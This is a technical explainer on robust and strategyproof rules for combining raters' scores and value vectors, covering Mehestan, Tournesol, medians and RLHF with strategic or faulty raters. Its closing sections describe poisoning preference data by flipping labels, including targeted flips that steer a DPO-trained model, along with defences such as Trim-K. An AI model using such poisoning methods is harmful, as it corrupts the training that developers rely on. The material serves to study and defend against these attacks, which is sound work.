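- Any two raters have at least two items in common to which each of them gives different scores.
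- Every item has at least N₀ raters, where N₀ may depend on the true scores but not on who scored what.

Allouah and colleagues proved that rescaling each rater's scores separately and then combining them item by item can't satisfy this requirement. The theorem covers the two common rescaling methods, min-max and dividing by each rater's standard deviation, followed by the mean, the median or the regularised median. In the proof, the items have true scores of 1, 2, 3 and so on, and every rater scores the first two items and one other. That other item is always the rater's favourite, so min-max rescaling gives it a 1 whether its true score is 3 or 300, and nearly all the items end up with the same score. As the numbers of items and raters grow, the correlation between the result and the true scores falls to zero.

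One remedy for different scales is to have all raters score the same few reference items and to adjust each rater's scale using those scores. Allouah and colleagues point out that such methods usually lack Lipschitz resilience, because the results can jump when the set of reference items or raters changes.

### The Mehestan algorithm

The algorithm that Allouah and colleagues propose, Mehestan, finds a common scale by comparing raters with each other. They named it after an early Asian parliament. It works as follows:

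1. Apply min-max rescaling to each rater's scores.
2. For each pair of raters, compare the gaps between items that both have scored. If Ana's gap between two items is 0.5 and Ben's is 0.25, Ben in effect votes to multiply Ana's scores by 0.5. Average his votes over all the pairs of items they share, then combine the votes of all the raters into one multiplier for Ana.
3. Multiply everyone's scores by their own multipliers. Then compare levels in the same way, so that each rater votes on a constant to add to the other raters' scores.
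4. Add the constants and take the regularised median of each item's scores.

In the five-item example, half the votes on the first group's multiplier are 1 and half are 0.5, so the multiplier is 0.75. For the second group, half are 1 and half are 2, which gives 1.5. The first group's scores become 0, 0.375 and 0.75, and the second group's become 0, 0.375, 1.125 and 1.5. Both groups now agree on the two items they share, so neither needs a shift. With enough raters, the five results are 0, 0.375, 0.75, 1.125 and 1.5, which are in the right proportions.

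A common scale gives faulty raters a new way to attack. They can vote for a tiny multiplier that would make an honest rater with a strong preference look almost indifferent. Steps 2 and 3 therefore combine the votes with a *clipped mean*. The algorithm finds the regularised median of the votes, moves any vote too far from it to the edge of an allowed range, and averages the results. The range widens as more raters take part. For votes between −10 and 10 and L = 0.5, 160 raters are enough that no vote is clipped and the result is the plain mean.

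Each robust step uses a limit of L/7 instead of L, because one rater can affect the multipliers, the shifts and the final scores, and these effects add up. Allouah and colleagues proved that the whole algorithm is then L-Lipschitz resilient and satisfies sparse unanimity with

N₀ = (8/L) × (largest gap between true scores / smallest nonzero gap)²

For the five items, the largest gap is 4 and the smallest is 1, so 1,280 raters per item are enough for L = 0.1. Halving L doubles this number. Fewer raters may also be enough, and the team leaves open whether some such trade-off is unavoidable.

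The second condition of sparse unanimity is also hard to meet on a large platform. If each rater scores a random 100 of 10,000 items, two raters have only one item in common on average, but the condition requires at least two for every pair. Mehestan can still run using only the pairs of raters it can compare, but the theorem no longer applies. The scaling steps are also slow, since their running time can grow with the square of the number of raters times the square of the number of items. A platform can reduce the computation by updating the scales only occasionally.

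### How Mehestan performed in simulations

Allouah and colleagues tested Mehestan on artificial data with 150 raters and 300 items. They drew the true scores from a bell curve and gave each honest rater a random scale and shift. The chance that a rater scored an item ranged from 2.5% to 20%. To make the gaps uneven, they deleted the scores that half the raters gave the best fifth of the items and the scores that the other half gave the worst fifth. They measured the correlation between each method's results and the true scores over 20 runs.

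The experiments compared Mehestan, with L = 0.1 and with no limit on L, to two simpler methods, the median of the raw scores and the median after min-max rescaling. Without faulty raters, the median of the raw scores failed to recover the true scores. Mehestan recovered them once raters had scored enough items, while min-max rescaling fell short even when raters scored the largest share of items. When raters scored very few items, min-max rescaling did better than Mehestan. Two raters who each score 2.5% of the items have about 0.13 items in common on average, so few pairs of raters can be compared. At 20%, they have about eight in common. Setting L to 0.1 made Mehestan only slightly less accurate when no rater was faulty.

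Mehestan's advantage was greater when a few items had extreme true scores. Min-max rescaling performed very poorly in those cases because it squeezes all the ordinary items together.

In the tests with faulty raters, the density was 10% and the faulty share ranged from 0 to 14%. The faulty raters all submitted the same random scores, covering every item. Mehestan was more robust with L = 0.1 than with no limit, where faulty raters could distort the common scale. The test was severe because honest raters each scored only about 8% of the items after the deletions, so at a faulty share of 14%, the average item had about twice as many faulty scores as honest ones.

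The attack was mild, though, because random lists don't target any item or anyone's scale. The honest raters also agreed completely apart from their scales, which is unlikely on a real platform. The good results with L = 0.1 are hard to reconcile with the published formulas. At a limit of L/7, an item with 12 raters, the average at this density, can score at most 0.17. Most items would reach their maximum, so their scores would reflect the number of raters more than quality. The experiments may have used a looser limit in the final step.

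### Recovering a majority's preferences

Sparse unanimity is a minimal test, since it applies only when every rater agrees. In early slides on the project, Allouah and colleagues aimed to recover the preferences of an honest majority. In the 2024 paper, they call this stronger property *sparse majority* and conjecture that no Lipschitz-resilient rule can satisfy it, even if each member of the majority scores plenty of items.

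Suppose 51 raters prefer item A to item B and 49 prefer B to A. The result must put A first, but if three of the 51 leave, it must put B first. Under Lipschitz resilience, three departures can change each score by at most 3L, so the gap between A and B was at most 6L before they left. When L is small, a rule that follows narrow majorities therefore can't give the two items clearly different scores in a close vote. This doesn't prove the conjecture, because a rule could keep the scores nearly equal whenever a vote is close.

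### When one person has many accounts

In every guarantee that depends on f, f is the number of faulty accounts, not people. Suppose 1,000 honest people each report a vector of ten values. Convex validity can tolerate 99 faulty accounts, so an attacker can defeat it by creating 100. The ordinary median withstands 999 and fails at 1,000. If new accounts cost nothing, the attacker can exceed any such limit, and recruiting more honest raters only raises the number of accounts the attacker needs. Allouah and colleagues cite a report that Facebook removed 15 billion fake accounts in two years.

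Lipschitz resilience has the same weakness. With L = 0.5, one person with twenty accounts can raise an unrated item's score to 10. Lowering L to 0.1 raises the number of accounts needed to 100, but then 100 honest raters are also needed to produce the same score.

Correlated raters include AI models that make the same mistakes and, in the extreme case, accounts controlled by one person. A platform can reduce the influence of such accounts by giving every account a *voting right*, a weight that reflects how likely the account is to belong to a distinct person. In the regularised median, the combiner multiplies each account's term |z − x| by its voting right. Allouah and colleagues extend Lipschitz resilience to this case, so that a change in voting rights moves each score by at most L times the total change. A person who splits one full voting right among 100 accounts therefore gains no extra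 influence.

Giving each unverified account a small weight isn't enough. If the weight is 0.01, then 10,000 fake accounts have as much influence as 100 verified people. The platform must either give unverified accounts no weight or limit their combined weight, and both options reduce the influence of honest people who can't or won't prove who they are.

### Tournesol

Tournesol is an open platform where volunteers compare YouTube videos to produce recommendations. Hoang, one of the designers of Mehestan, belongs to the Tournesol association. Under the platform's original design, an account's voting right depends partly on its email address, which counts for more if it comes from a domain where one person can't easily get many addresses. Trust then spreads between users, so someone without such an address can still gain influence.

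The documentation of the current software, Tournesol's *Pipeline*, lists six components:

1. Trust propagation starts from the trust that some accounts have at the outset and spreads it through users who vouch for each other.
2. Preference learning builds a model of each user's preferences from that user's data.
3. The next component assigns voting rights to each user.
4. Scaling puts the users' models on a common scale.
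5. Aggregation combines them.
6. Post-processing prepares the combined results for use.

The original design used an adapted version of Mehestan for scaling. The software package, Solidago, is public, so outsiders can inspect the rules and run them on artificial data. Tournesol's browser extension, updated in May 2026, shows the recommendations on YouTube's home page and prompts users to compare videos they have just watched.

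Vouching lets the platform include people whom an email check would leave out, but attackers can also exploit it. If a trusted user could vouch for any number of accounts at full strength, one dishonest user could give a thousand fake accounts full voting rights. A safe system has to limit the total trust each user can pass on. Email checks have a similar weakness, because whoever runs a trusted domain can create new addresses on it.

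Identity checks also don't stop real people from acting together. If a company pays 1,000 people to praise its video, each passes the check and has a full voting right. With L = 0.5, the limit on their combined influence is 500, so the guarantee no longer protects the video's score on a scale that ends at 10.

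## Raters who misreport to get their way

A genuine rater may still lie to get a result they prefer. Residents who answer a survey about city priorities all have a stake in the outcome, so any or all of them may misreport strategically. Assuming that at most f raters are faulty then gives no protection. But strategic raters are more predictable than faulty ones, because each has a true vector and wants the result to be close to it.

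A rule is *strategyproof* if no rater can bring the result closer to their true vector by reporting a different one, whatever the others report. "Closer" usually refers to straight-line distance, as in *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location* (Goel and Hann-Caruthers, 2020). Much of this research is about choosing a site for a public facility, but the same mathematics applies to value vectors.

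### The median of a single value

Suppose five raters each want a different weight for honesty: 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9. If they all tell the truth, the median is 0.3. The rater who wants 0.7 would like a higher median, but any report above 0.3 leaves it unchanged, and any report below 0.3 lowers it. The rater who wants 0.2 would like a lower median but can only raise it. No rater can gain by lying, whatever the others report.

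The mean of these reports is 0.44, and the rater who wants 0.7 can raise it to 0.50 by reporting 1. The trimmed mean with f = 1 is 0.40, and the same lie raises it to 0.47. El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that a rater can gain by lying even under the median, if the combiner takes the midpoint of the two middle reports. If two raters want 0.4 and 0.8, the first can report 0 and move the midpoint from 0.6 to 0.4. Always taking the lower middle report removes this incentive.

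Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that the ordinary median belongs to a larger family of strategyproof rules. The combiner adds fixed reports, called *phantoms*, to the real ones and takes the median of the combined set. The phantoms don't depend on the real reports, so the argument for truthfulness still holds. Moulin proved that a rule for a single value must be of this kind if it is strategyproof, treats raters equally and always gives a result that can't be changed to suit some raters better without suiting others worse. His proof assumes that raters report only their ideal number and, of two results on the same side of it, prefer the nearer one.

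Phantoms can also protect minorities. If 60 people support only honesty and 40 support only kindness, the ordinary median gives honesty all the weight. Adding 99 phantoms at 0.01, 0.02, up to 0.99 makes the median weight on honesty 0.60, the same as the average. No rater can move this result by more than 0.01, and nobody has a reason to exaggerate. For two values whose weights sum to one, such as tradition and hedonism in the European survey data, the median with phantoms seems better than the plain mean.

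The regularised median, which limits each rater's effect on a platform like Tournesol, also belongs to Moulin's family. For three raters and L = 0.5, its phantoms are at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Because the regularised median is in this family, a rater who has decided to score an item can't gain by misreporting the score. This guarantee doesn't cover the steps that put raters on a common scale.

### Several values

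The coordinate-wise median remains strategyproof if the number of raters is odd and each rater cares about the distance on each value separately. Squared straight-line distance is the sum of the squared distances on each value. A lie can't move the median on any value closer to the rater's true score, so it can't reduce the sum. This is still true if a rater cares ten times as much about honesty as about kindness. In *Straightforward Elections, Unanimity, and Phantom Voters*, Border and Jordan (1981) found that when raters' preferences on each value don't depend on the others, any strategyproof rule that returns the shared vector whenever everyone agrees must treat each value separately, using phantoms.

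The guarantee fails when a rater cares about the balance between values. Suppose three raters score kindness and freedom as (0.2, 0.1), (0.3, 0.9) and (0.5, 0.5). The median is (0.3, 0.5). If the third rater mainly wants the two values to count equally, reporting (0.5, 0.3) changes the median to (0.3, 0.3). This is a serious limitation when a system uses the weights to compare options, because the comparisons depend on the proportions between the weights.

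Rescaling the result to sum to one also creates a reason to lie. Suppose three raters divide their weight among honesty, kindness and freedom:

- Ana: (0.6, 0.4, 0)
- Ben: (0.2, 0, 0.8)
- Cara: (0.5, 0.5, 0)

The median is (0.5, 0.4, 0), which rescales to (0.56, 0.44, 0). If Cara reports (0.4, 0.6, 0) instead, the median is (0.4, 0.4, 0), which rescales to (0.5, 0.5, 0), exactly what she wants.

Raters can also gain by lying together. In an example from El-Mhamdi and colleagues, three raters truthfully report (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), at a distance of 1 from each of them. If they agree to report (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) instead, the median is only 0.82 from each of their true vectors.

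### Why the alternatives are so similar

If raters judge results by straight-line distance, there might be other strategyproof rules that don't treat the values separately. *Nonmanipulability in two dimensions* (Kim and Roush, 1984) largely ruled this out for two values. It proved that every strategyproof rule that treats raters equally, and whose result never jumps when a report changes slightly, is a coordinate-wise median with phantoms. The combiner can choose the axes, for example by using the sum and difference of the two values instead of the values themselves.

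*Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces* (Jia, 2026) extends this to any number of values, d, under three further conditions. The rule must return the shared vector when all raters agree, move by the same amount as the reports when they all shift equally, and stop any one rater from moving the result arbitrarily far. Every such rule sorts the reports along each of d perpendicular axes and takes the coordinate at a fixed position, such as the second lowest of five, but never the lowest or highest. The preprint is from September 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check its long proof.

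Raters can't gain by misreporting under the coordinate-wise median, but its total distance from the reports can be larger than the geometric median's. For two values and an odd number of raters, n, Goel and Hann-Caruthers proved that it is at most √2 × √(n² + 1)/(n + 1) times as large. This bound is 1.12 for three raters and approaches 1.41 for large groups. For any number of values, the bound is about 1.55, and Jia proved that no other strategyproof rule that treats at least three raters equally has a better worst case.

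### Gaming the geometric median

Every rater pulls on the geometric median with equal force, so a rater gains nothing by exaggerating along the same line, but can change the direction of the pull by lying. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give an example with three raters and two values. The first rater's report is so far to the right that this rater always pulls almost exactly to the right. The second reports (0, 0), and the third wants (0, 2).

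1. Three unit pulls cancel only if they are 120 degrees apart. This forces the result to lie on a line through (0, 0) that rises at 60 degrees.
2. If the third rater tells the truth, the result is about (0.58, 1.00), at a distance of 1.15 from what they want.
3. The closest point on the line is (0.87, 1.50), at a distance of 1. The third rater can get this result by reporting (0.37, 2.37).

Telling the truth therefore leaves the result about 1.15 times as far away as the best lie does.

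The gain can be much larger. Walsh (2020), in *Strategy Proof Mechanisms for Facility Location in Euclidean and Manhattan Space*, places four raters at (0, 0), (0, 2), (12, 0) and (12, 2), whose geometric median is (6, 1). If the rater at (12, 0) reports (12, 2), two reports coincide and the result moves to (12, 2). That rater's distance from the result falls from 6.1 to 2, a factor of three. Replacing 12 with 1,000 makes the factor 250, so no fixed limit on the gain holds for every set of reports. El-Mhamdi and colleagues proved the same theorem with a different construction, in which many raters' reports lie almost along a line.

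In Walsh's example, the raters disagree strongly about the first value and only slightly about the second. The liar gives way on the second value to join an ally and win on the first. El-Mhamdi and colleagues expect this to happen generally. A strategic rater's best report lies closer to the line along which most others disagree, so strategic reports look more polarised than the raters' true views. That gives everyone a stronger reason to do the same, and raters may end up ignoring every value except the most divisive one. El-Mhamdi and colleagues infer this escalation from their proof and haven't observed it among real raters.

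### Why large groups are safer

El-Mhamdi and colleagues proved that, for five or more values, the gain from misreporting is again limited when there are many raters and their reports come independently from a smooth distribution. In a large group, the results one rater can bring about form a small region shaped roughly like an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere). The region is longest in the direction where other raters are most polarised, because the pulls of distant raters on opposite sides barely change when the result moves between them.

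If the region is a sphere, a truthful report gives the best point in it. If the region is stretched, a truthful report pulls the result straight towards the rater's true vector and misses the best point. When the region is r times as long in its longest direction as in its shortest, telling the truth leaves the result at most (1 + r)/(2√r) times as far from the true vector as the best lie would. This factor is 1.25 for r = 4 and 2.6 for r = 25. The team proves the formula for two values and gives a looser limit of r for more, but the formula holds for any number of values by the Kantorovich inequality, a standard result.

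These factors overstate the temptation to lie for most people. In a large group, one rater can move the result only a tiny distance, so a lie can halve the gap between the result and what the rater wants only if that gap was already very small. People acting together can gain more. In the team's simulation, which used 500,000 reports of two values and gave a coordinated group 1% of the voting power, the group's largest gain grew as the reports became more stretched in one direction.

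El-Mhamdi and colleagues propose a *skewed geometric median* to reduce the incentive to lie. The combiner shrinks or stretches the scale of some values, computes the geometric median and restores the original scale. This can weaken the pull along polarised values and strengthen it along others. With the right scaling, a rater in a very large group has almost nothing to gain by lying. But the team doesn't know whether the right scaling always exists or how to compute it, and raters who care about different values would require different scalings. The method also doesn't help in Walsh's example, because two of the four reports coincide and so fix the geometric median on any scale.

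### Averaging in Moral Machine-style systems

Feffer and colleagues modelled a majority and a minority, each with a single true vector, to study how strategic behaviour affects the average that Noothigattu and colleagues used for the Moral Machine. Only the direction of a report matters in this model, so every report has length one. The two options in each pair that the system compares differ in a random direction, so the share of decisions on which two vectors disagree is proportional to the angle between them.

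When everyone is honest, a 25% minority whose vector is at right angles to the majority's wins only about 20% of disputes. The average vector is 18.4 degrees from the majority's, out of the 90 degrees between the two groups' vectors, so the minority wins 18.4/90 of the disputes.

Now suppose the groups choose their reports strategically. The majority can tilt its reported vector 19.5 degrees away from the minority's, so that the two sideways pulls cancel. The average then points exactly where the majority wants, and the minority wins no disputes. The minority can't do better by changing its report, because its vector is already at right angles to the average, where it pulls as hard as possible. This outcome is therefore an *equilibrium*, in which neither group gains by changing its report alone. Feffer and colleagues proved that the majority wins every dispute in every equilibrium of this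 kind.

An equilibrium doesn't always exist. If the groups' vectors point in nearly opposite directions, the minority can pull the average to either side of the majority's vector, and the majority can cancel only one of these pulls at a time, so one group or the other always has a reason to change its report. This happens when the vectors are at least 160.5 degrees apart for a minority of 25%, and at least 138 degrees apart for a minority of 40%. The analysis doesn't cover groups that choose their reports at random.

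Feffer and colleagues argue that members of a group don't have to collude, because they all want the same result and each can work out the best report from the group sizes and the direction of the average. The argument is informal, and it doesn't show that thousands of people would settle on the same lie without coordinating. In the model, people also report vectors directly, while Moral Machine users only choose between outcomes, so they can't lie as precisely. The equilibrium describes what well-organised groups could do, and the study contains no evidence that Moral Machine users did it.

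The obvious remedies have drawbacks. Under either median, the larger group in this model wins every dispute, even when everyone is honest. Another method, *random dictatorship*, uses the vector of one rater picked at random. Nobody gains by lying, since a report matters only when it decides the result, and a 25% minority wins 25% of disputes on average. But a single draw could set the policy of every self-driving car, with everyone else's views ignored. The method also protects poorly against faults, because if 10% of raters are faulty, there is a 10% chance that one of them decides everything.

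| Rule | Can one rater gain by lying? | Is the result always in the hull of the reports? | Disputes won by the 25% minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | Yes | Yes | 20% if everyone is honest, none in equilibrium |
| Coordinate-wise median, odd number of raters | No, if they care about each value separately | Only with one or two values | None |
| Geometric median | Yes | Yes | None |
| Random dictatorship | No | Yes | 25% on average |

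### Truthfulness or unanimity

The coordinate-wise median can reverse a preference that all honest raters share, as it did with five raters and three values, because its result can lie outside the hull of the reports. The geometric median always stays inside that hull, but raters can gain by misreporting. A cleverer rule can't avoid the choice between these two flaws. Walsh reports that Peters and colleagues proved in 1992 that, with three or more values, no rule can be strategyproof, treat raters equally and always return a *Pareto-optimal* result. A result is Pareto optimal if no other result would be closer to some raters and no further from the rest.

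For straight-line distance, this is the same as lying in the convex hull of the raters' true vectors. Moving a result from outside the hull to the hull's nearest point brings it closer to every true vector, but any move from a point inside the hull takes it further from at least one of them.

With two values and an odd number of raters, the coordinate-wise median meets all three requirements. More than half the raters are at or below the median on each value, so at least one is at or below it on both. The same reasoning works for every combination of above and below, so there are reports in all four corners around the median, which puts it inside the hull. With three values, the argument fails because three majorities needn't have a member in common.

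Three weights that must sum to one form a two-dimensional problem, because any two of them determine the third. The combiner can take the median weight on freedom and the median difference between the weights on honesty and kindness, then compute all three weights from these. If the number of raters is odd and they judge results by straight-line distance from their own preferred weights, this rule is strategyproof. Its result also stays in the convex hull of the reported vectors and needs no rescaling to sum to one. But the rule doesn't treat the values equally. If three raters each put all their weight on a different value, the result is (1/2, 1/2, 0), where freedom gets nothing only because of the choice of axes.

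With four or more such values, the combiner has to give something up. The coordinate-wise median is appealing because people who are good at predicting others' reports get no advantage over people who simply answer the question. The combiner also gets sincere reports, which can show where people disagree. This matters most on a small panel whose members know each other's positions, such as a committee that sets a budget. The median's main weakness for budgets is that the weights must be rescaled, which gives raters a reason to lie again. Sui and Boutilier warn more generally, in *Approximately Strategy-proof Mechanisms for (Constrained) Facility Location*, that constraints on the result often break guarantees of truthfulness and efficiency.

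The geometric median is in the convex hull of the reports, so its weights are already non-negative and sum to one, and it needs no rescaling. It also respects every comparison on which all the reports agree. But if raters lie, the hull of their reports may differ from the hull of their true vectors, so the result can violate a preference they all hold. The rule is therefore most suitable when lying is difficult or gains them little, as in a large survey where nobody knows the other answers and no organised group takes part.

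A combiner that uses the coordinate-wise median when it lies in the hull and the geometric median otherwise can't be strategyproof either, by the theorem of Peters and colleagues. A rater who prefers the geometric median's result could lie to push the coordinate-wise median outside the hull.

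## Value vectors inferred from pairwise comparisons

Many people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to put numbers on their values, so AI developers often collect comparisons and infer the weights from them. The combiner then works with estimates of the raters' vectors, or never has a separate vector for each rater.

### From choices to a reward

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains an AI model in three steps:

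1. Raters see two answers to the same request and choose the better one.
2. The developer fits a reward function, which gives higher scores to the kinds of answers that raters chose.
3. The developer trains the model to produce answers with high rewards.

The second step usually uses the *Bradley-Terry model*, which turns a difference in reward into a probability. If answers A and B have rewards a and b, a rater chooses A with probability eᵃ/(eᵃ + eᵇ). The rater chooses A 73% of the time if A's reward is higher by 1, and 88% of the time if it is higher by 2. When the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, fitting the model means finding the weights that make the observed choices most probable.

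Developers usually pool all the raters' choices and fit a single vector, which hides how each rater chose. Suppose half the raters always choose the more honest answer and half always choose the kinder one. On pairs that trade honesty against kindness, the pooled choices split evenly, as they would if every rater were indifferent. With only one vector, the combiner also can't take a median or find a safe set. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that pooled fitting behaves like the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for every option ranked below it. Under that rule, raters can gain by misreporting their preferences.

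### Fitting a vector to each rater

If the data records who made each choice, the combiner can fit a separate vector to each rater and then apply any of the rules for combining vectors. The cost is sampling error. For a rater who makes m comparisons, Kleine Buening and colleagues use a standard bound in which the error is at most a constant times

(2 + eᴿ + e⁻ᴿ) × √((d + log(1/δ))/m)

with probability at least 1 − δ, where R is the largest reward an answer can have. The first factor is about 5 for R = 1 and 22 for R = 3. It grows because a rater with strong preferences nearly always chooses the same way, so each choice reveals little about how strong the preference is.

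The bound measures error only in the directions that the comparisons cover. If the two options in each of a rater's pairs respect freedom equally, we can't infer that rater's weight on freedom from the choices.

In the Moral Machine data, the average visitor made 14 choices, but the model has 23 weights. With fewer choices than weights, some vector usually scores the chosen option higher in every comparison, and doubling that vector makes the choices more probable under the model. The fitted weights therefore grow without limit unless the combiner caps them or penalises large ones. With d = 23 weights, bringing √(d/m) down to 0.1 would take m = 2,300 choices per visitor.

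Sampling error also weakens the guarantees of the combination rules. Noisy fits raise the variance among honest reports, even if the raters agree completely, and this raises the error that κ allows. Convex validity applies to the fitted vectors instead of the true ones, so the combined vector can contradict a comparison on which all honest raters agree.

### How one strategic rater can take over

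Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that raters care about which answers the trained system gives. A strategic rater answers every comparison as if they had a different vector. They measure the system's quality by its *welfare*, the average reward it gives the raters according to their true vectors.

Suppose Ana cares only about honesty, so her value vector is (1, 0), and Ben cares only about kindness, so his is (0, 1). The system chooses between answer A, with features (1/2, 1/2), and answer B, with features (3/4, 0), by picking the one with the higher total reward. If both raters are truthful, the total is 1 for A and 3/4 for B, so the system picks A, which is worth 1/2 to Ana. If Ana instead responds to the comparisons as if her vector were (1, −1), A's total falls to 1/2 and the system picks B, which is worth 3/4 to her. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the same kind of lie works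 against a method that maximises the reward of the worst-off rater.

They also prove that a single strategic rater can destroy almost all the welfare under an existing method that maximises a cautious estimate of average reward. A version of their example has eleven raters and three attributes, honesty, kindness and length:

- Ten raters have the vector (0.1, 0, 0).
- One rater has the vector (0, 1, 0).
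- Answer A has features (0.99, 0, 0), and answer B has features (0, 0.01, 1).

The true totals are 0.99 for A and 0.01 for B. No rater cares about length, but suppose the eleventh pretends to care only about length and reports the vector (0, 0, 1). B's total then becomes 1 and the system gives B, so the raters get about 1% of the reward they could have had.

This example depends on the honest raters having short vectors. If the combiner rescaled every vector to length one, A's total would be 9.9 and the lie would fail. But rescaling doesn't always remove the incentive to lie. Ana's lie still works after rescaling, by 0.53 to 0.50.

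### The price of truthfulness

With n raters, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/n of the best possible welfare in the worst case, however many comparisons each rater makes. That is 20% for five raters and 1% for 100. The coordinate-wise median is no exception. It is strategyproof when raters judge the combined vector value by value, but here they judge the answer that the system chooses.

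Kleine Buening and colleagues prove the limit by treating each possible answer as a candidate in an election:

1. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if three or more candidates can win, the only strategyproof rule without randomness always picks one particular rater's favourite.
2. Suppose that rater's favourite is worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, while another answer is worth almost 1 to them and 1 to everyone else. The rule picks the favourite, for a total of 1, although the other answer would give a total of almost n.
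3. A rule that only ever chooses between the same two answers is also strategyproof, but both answers may be nearly worthless.
4. With randomness, a strategyproof rule must be a lottery over rules of these two kinds. Suppose each rater has a different favourite, worth nothing to the others, and everyone has the same second choice, worth almost as much. Picking a random rater's favourite again gives a total of 1 instead of almost n.

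Random dictatorship reaches the limit if no answer has negative value for any rater. Each rater has a 1/n chance of being picked and values their favourite answer at least as much as the best compromise.

### The pessimistic median

To get around the limit, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the choices that the system faces. They assume that it can set the average level of each feature independently, so that any amount of honesty is compatible with any amount of kindness. Their method, the *pessimistic median*, then works as follows:

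1. Fit a vector to each rater's choices.
2. Draw a region around each fitted vector that is large enough to contain the vector the rater answered from, with high probability. Its radius is about √((d + log(n/δ))/m).
3. Pick one vector from each region and take their coordinate-wise median. Do this for every possible combination of vectors, to get a set of possible medians.
4. Score each policy (each way the system could behave) by its lowest average reward under any of these medians.
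5. Choose the policy with the highest such score.

The caution in step 4 avoids policies that look good only because the comparisons reveal little about them.

If the fitted vectors were exact, each rater would do best by reporting truthfully, whatever the others did. Because the features are independent, the best policy sets each one as high as possible if its median weight is positive and as low as possible if it is negative. If a rater who wants more kindness reports truthfully and the median weight on kindness is still negative, lying couldn't have made it positive.

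Sampling error can change the sign of a median, so the guarantee is only approximate. A rater's gain from lying is at most a constant times C√((d + log(n/δ))/m), where C measures how well the rater's comparisons cover every policy the system might adopt. Raters can't alter C, because it depends on the pairs they see and not on how they answer.

When everyone is truthful, the method's stated loss of welfare is at most a constant times

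√(d log(n/δ)/n) + n × C* × √((d + log(n/δ))/m)

where C* is the worst coverage of the best policy in any rater's comparisons. The same bound applies if raters follow any strategy that is at least as good as every alternative whatever the others do.

The first term needs an assumption the paper doesn't state. The proof treats the raters' true vectors as independent draws from one distribution and relies on their median approaching their mean as n grows. This is true of symmetric distributions, but not in general. Suppose 60% of raters give long answers a weight of −0.1 and the rest give them a weight of 1. The mean is 0.34, so long answers maximise welfare, but the median stays at −0.1 however many raters there are.

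The second term suggests that adding raters makes the result worse unless each rater makes many more comparisons. Ignoring constants, logarithms and coverage, it is as small as the first term only when m is at least n³, or a million comparisons per rater when there are 100 raters. The true requirement is probably much lower. On any one value, a median can't move further than the largest error in a single report, so if the comparisons cover all the values evenly, √d can replace the factor of n in the second term. Then m has to be about dn, which is 500 for 100 raters and five values.

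The most serious limitation is the assumption that features are independent. If the system can maximise every feature at once, only the signs of the weights matter. People need value vectors mainly when they must trade one feature off against another, as with a fixed budget or an answer that can't be both fully honest and kind. The guarantee doesn't apply in those cases. The paper's case for the method is entirely theoretical.

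### Faulty raters and faulty comparisons

Comparisons allow two ways of counting faults. Suppose 100 raters make 50 comparisons each:

| Fault | Share of raters at fault | Share of comparisons at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Ten raters answer everything wrongly | 10% | 10% |
| The same ten raters make 500 comparisons each | 10% | 53% |
| Every rater gets five comparisons wrong | 100% | 10% |

Fitting a vector to each rater and taking a median handles the second case, because each rater contributes only one vector no matter how many comparisons they make. This method has no Byzantine guarantee in the third case, where no rater is entirely honest. A method that tolerates a share of bad comparisons handles the third case but fails in the second.

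Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026) measure faults by the share of comparison records that are corrupted in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*. They study several agents, such as self-driving cars, that each have their own rewards. An attacker may inspect the data and change a share ε of the records in any way, where ε is below one half. Each record contains a label for every agent, so if one agent's labels are all wrong, every record is corrupted and the paper's guarantee no longer applies.

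Nika and colleagues' method fits each agent's weights while setting aside the comparisons that fit worst, then looks for strategies that no agent would want to change alone. It guarantees a limit on the total that the agents could still gain by such changes. With n agents, a corrupted share ε and plenty of data, the limit grows almost in proportion to nε if the clean data covers every direction, and to n√ε if it covers only the equilibrium strategies and changes by a single agent. Under the weaker condition, reducing the corrupted share from 4% to 1% only halves the limit. Nika and colleagues note that a 2025 method for a single agent also achieved √ε. Their first two algorithms take too long to run, so they offer a faster one that finds a weaker kind of equilibrium.

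### Defending against flipped labels

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) adjusts the AI model directly, without a separate reward function, to make the chosen answers more probable and the rejected ones less so. Most DPO data is pooled, so a defence has to work without a record of who made each comparison.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, proposed a defence against an attacker who reverses at most K of N comparisons. They mainly study a simplified model in which each answer's score is a weighted sum of its features. Each comparison pulls the weights along the difference between the two answers' features. If the model gives the chosen answer probability p, the pull has strength 1 − p. Flipping the label reverses the pull and gives it strength p, so the total change is always (1 − p) + p = 1 times the size of the feature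 difference.

This means the combiner can calculate how much damage each flip could do before training starts, without knowing which labels are false. *Trim-K* discards the K comparisons with the largest possible impact, and *Soft-Trim-K* gives them less weight. Neither method tries to identify the flipped labels. Both suppress comparisons between the most different answers, and these comparisons are often the most informative about raters' values.

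For any K flips, Trim-K limits the change in each training step to the bias from discarding clean comparisons plus Kδ/(N − K), where δ is the largest impact among the remaining comparisons. If training stays within a bounded region, the final weights also stay within a fixed distance of those from clean data. But the theorem doesn't show that trimming helps, because Yang and colleagues' explicit formula for Trim-K never gives a smaller limit than the one that holds without a defence, which is the sum of the K largest impacts divided by N.

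They tested the methods on 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset drawn from Reddit, and flipped 30% of the labels in three ways. One attack flipped labels at random, one flipped those with the largest impact, and one chose flips that steered the model towards a particular target. The table shows how far each model's choice probabilities were from those of a model trained on the original labels.

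| Method | No flips | Random | Largest impact | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO without a defence | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| DPO with a penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with a penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Correction for random flips | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

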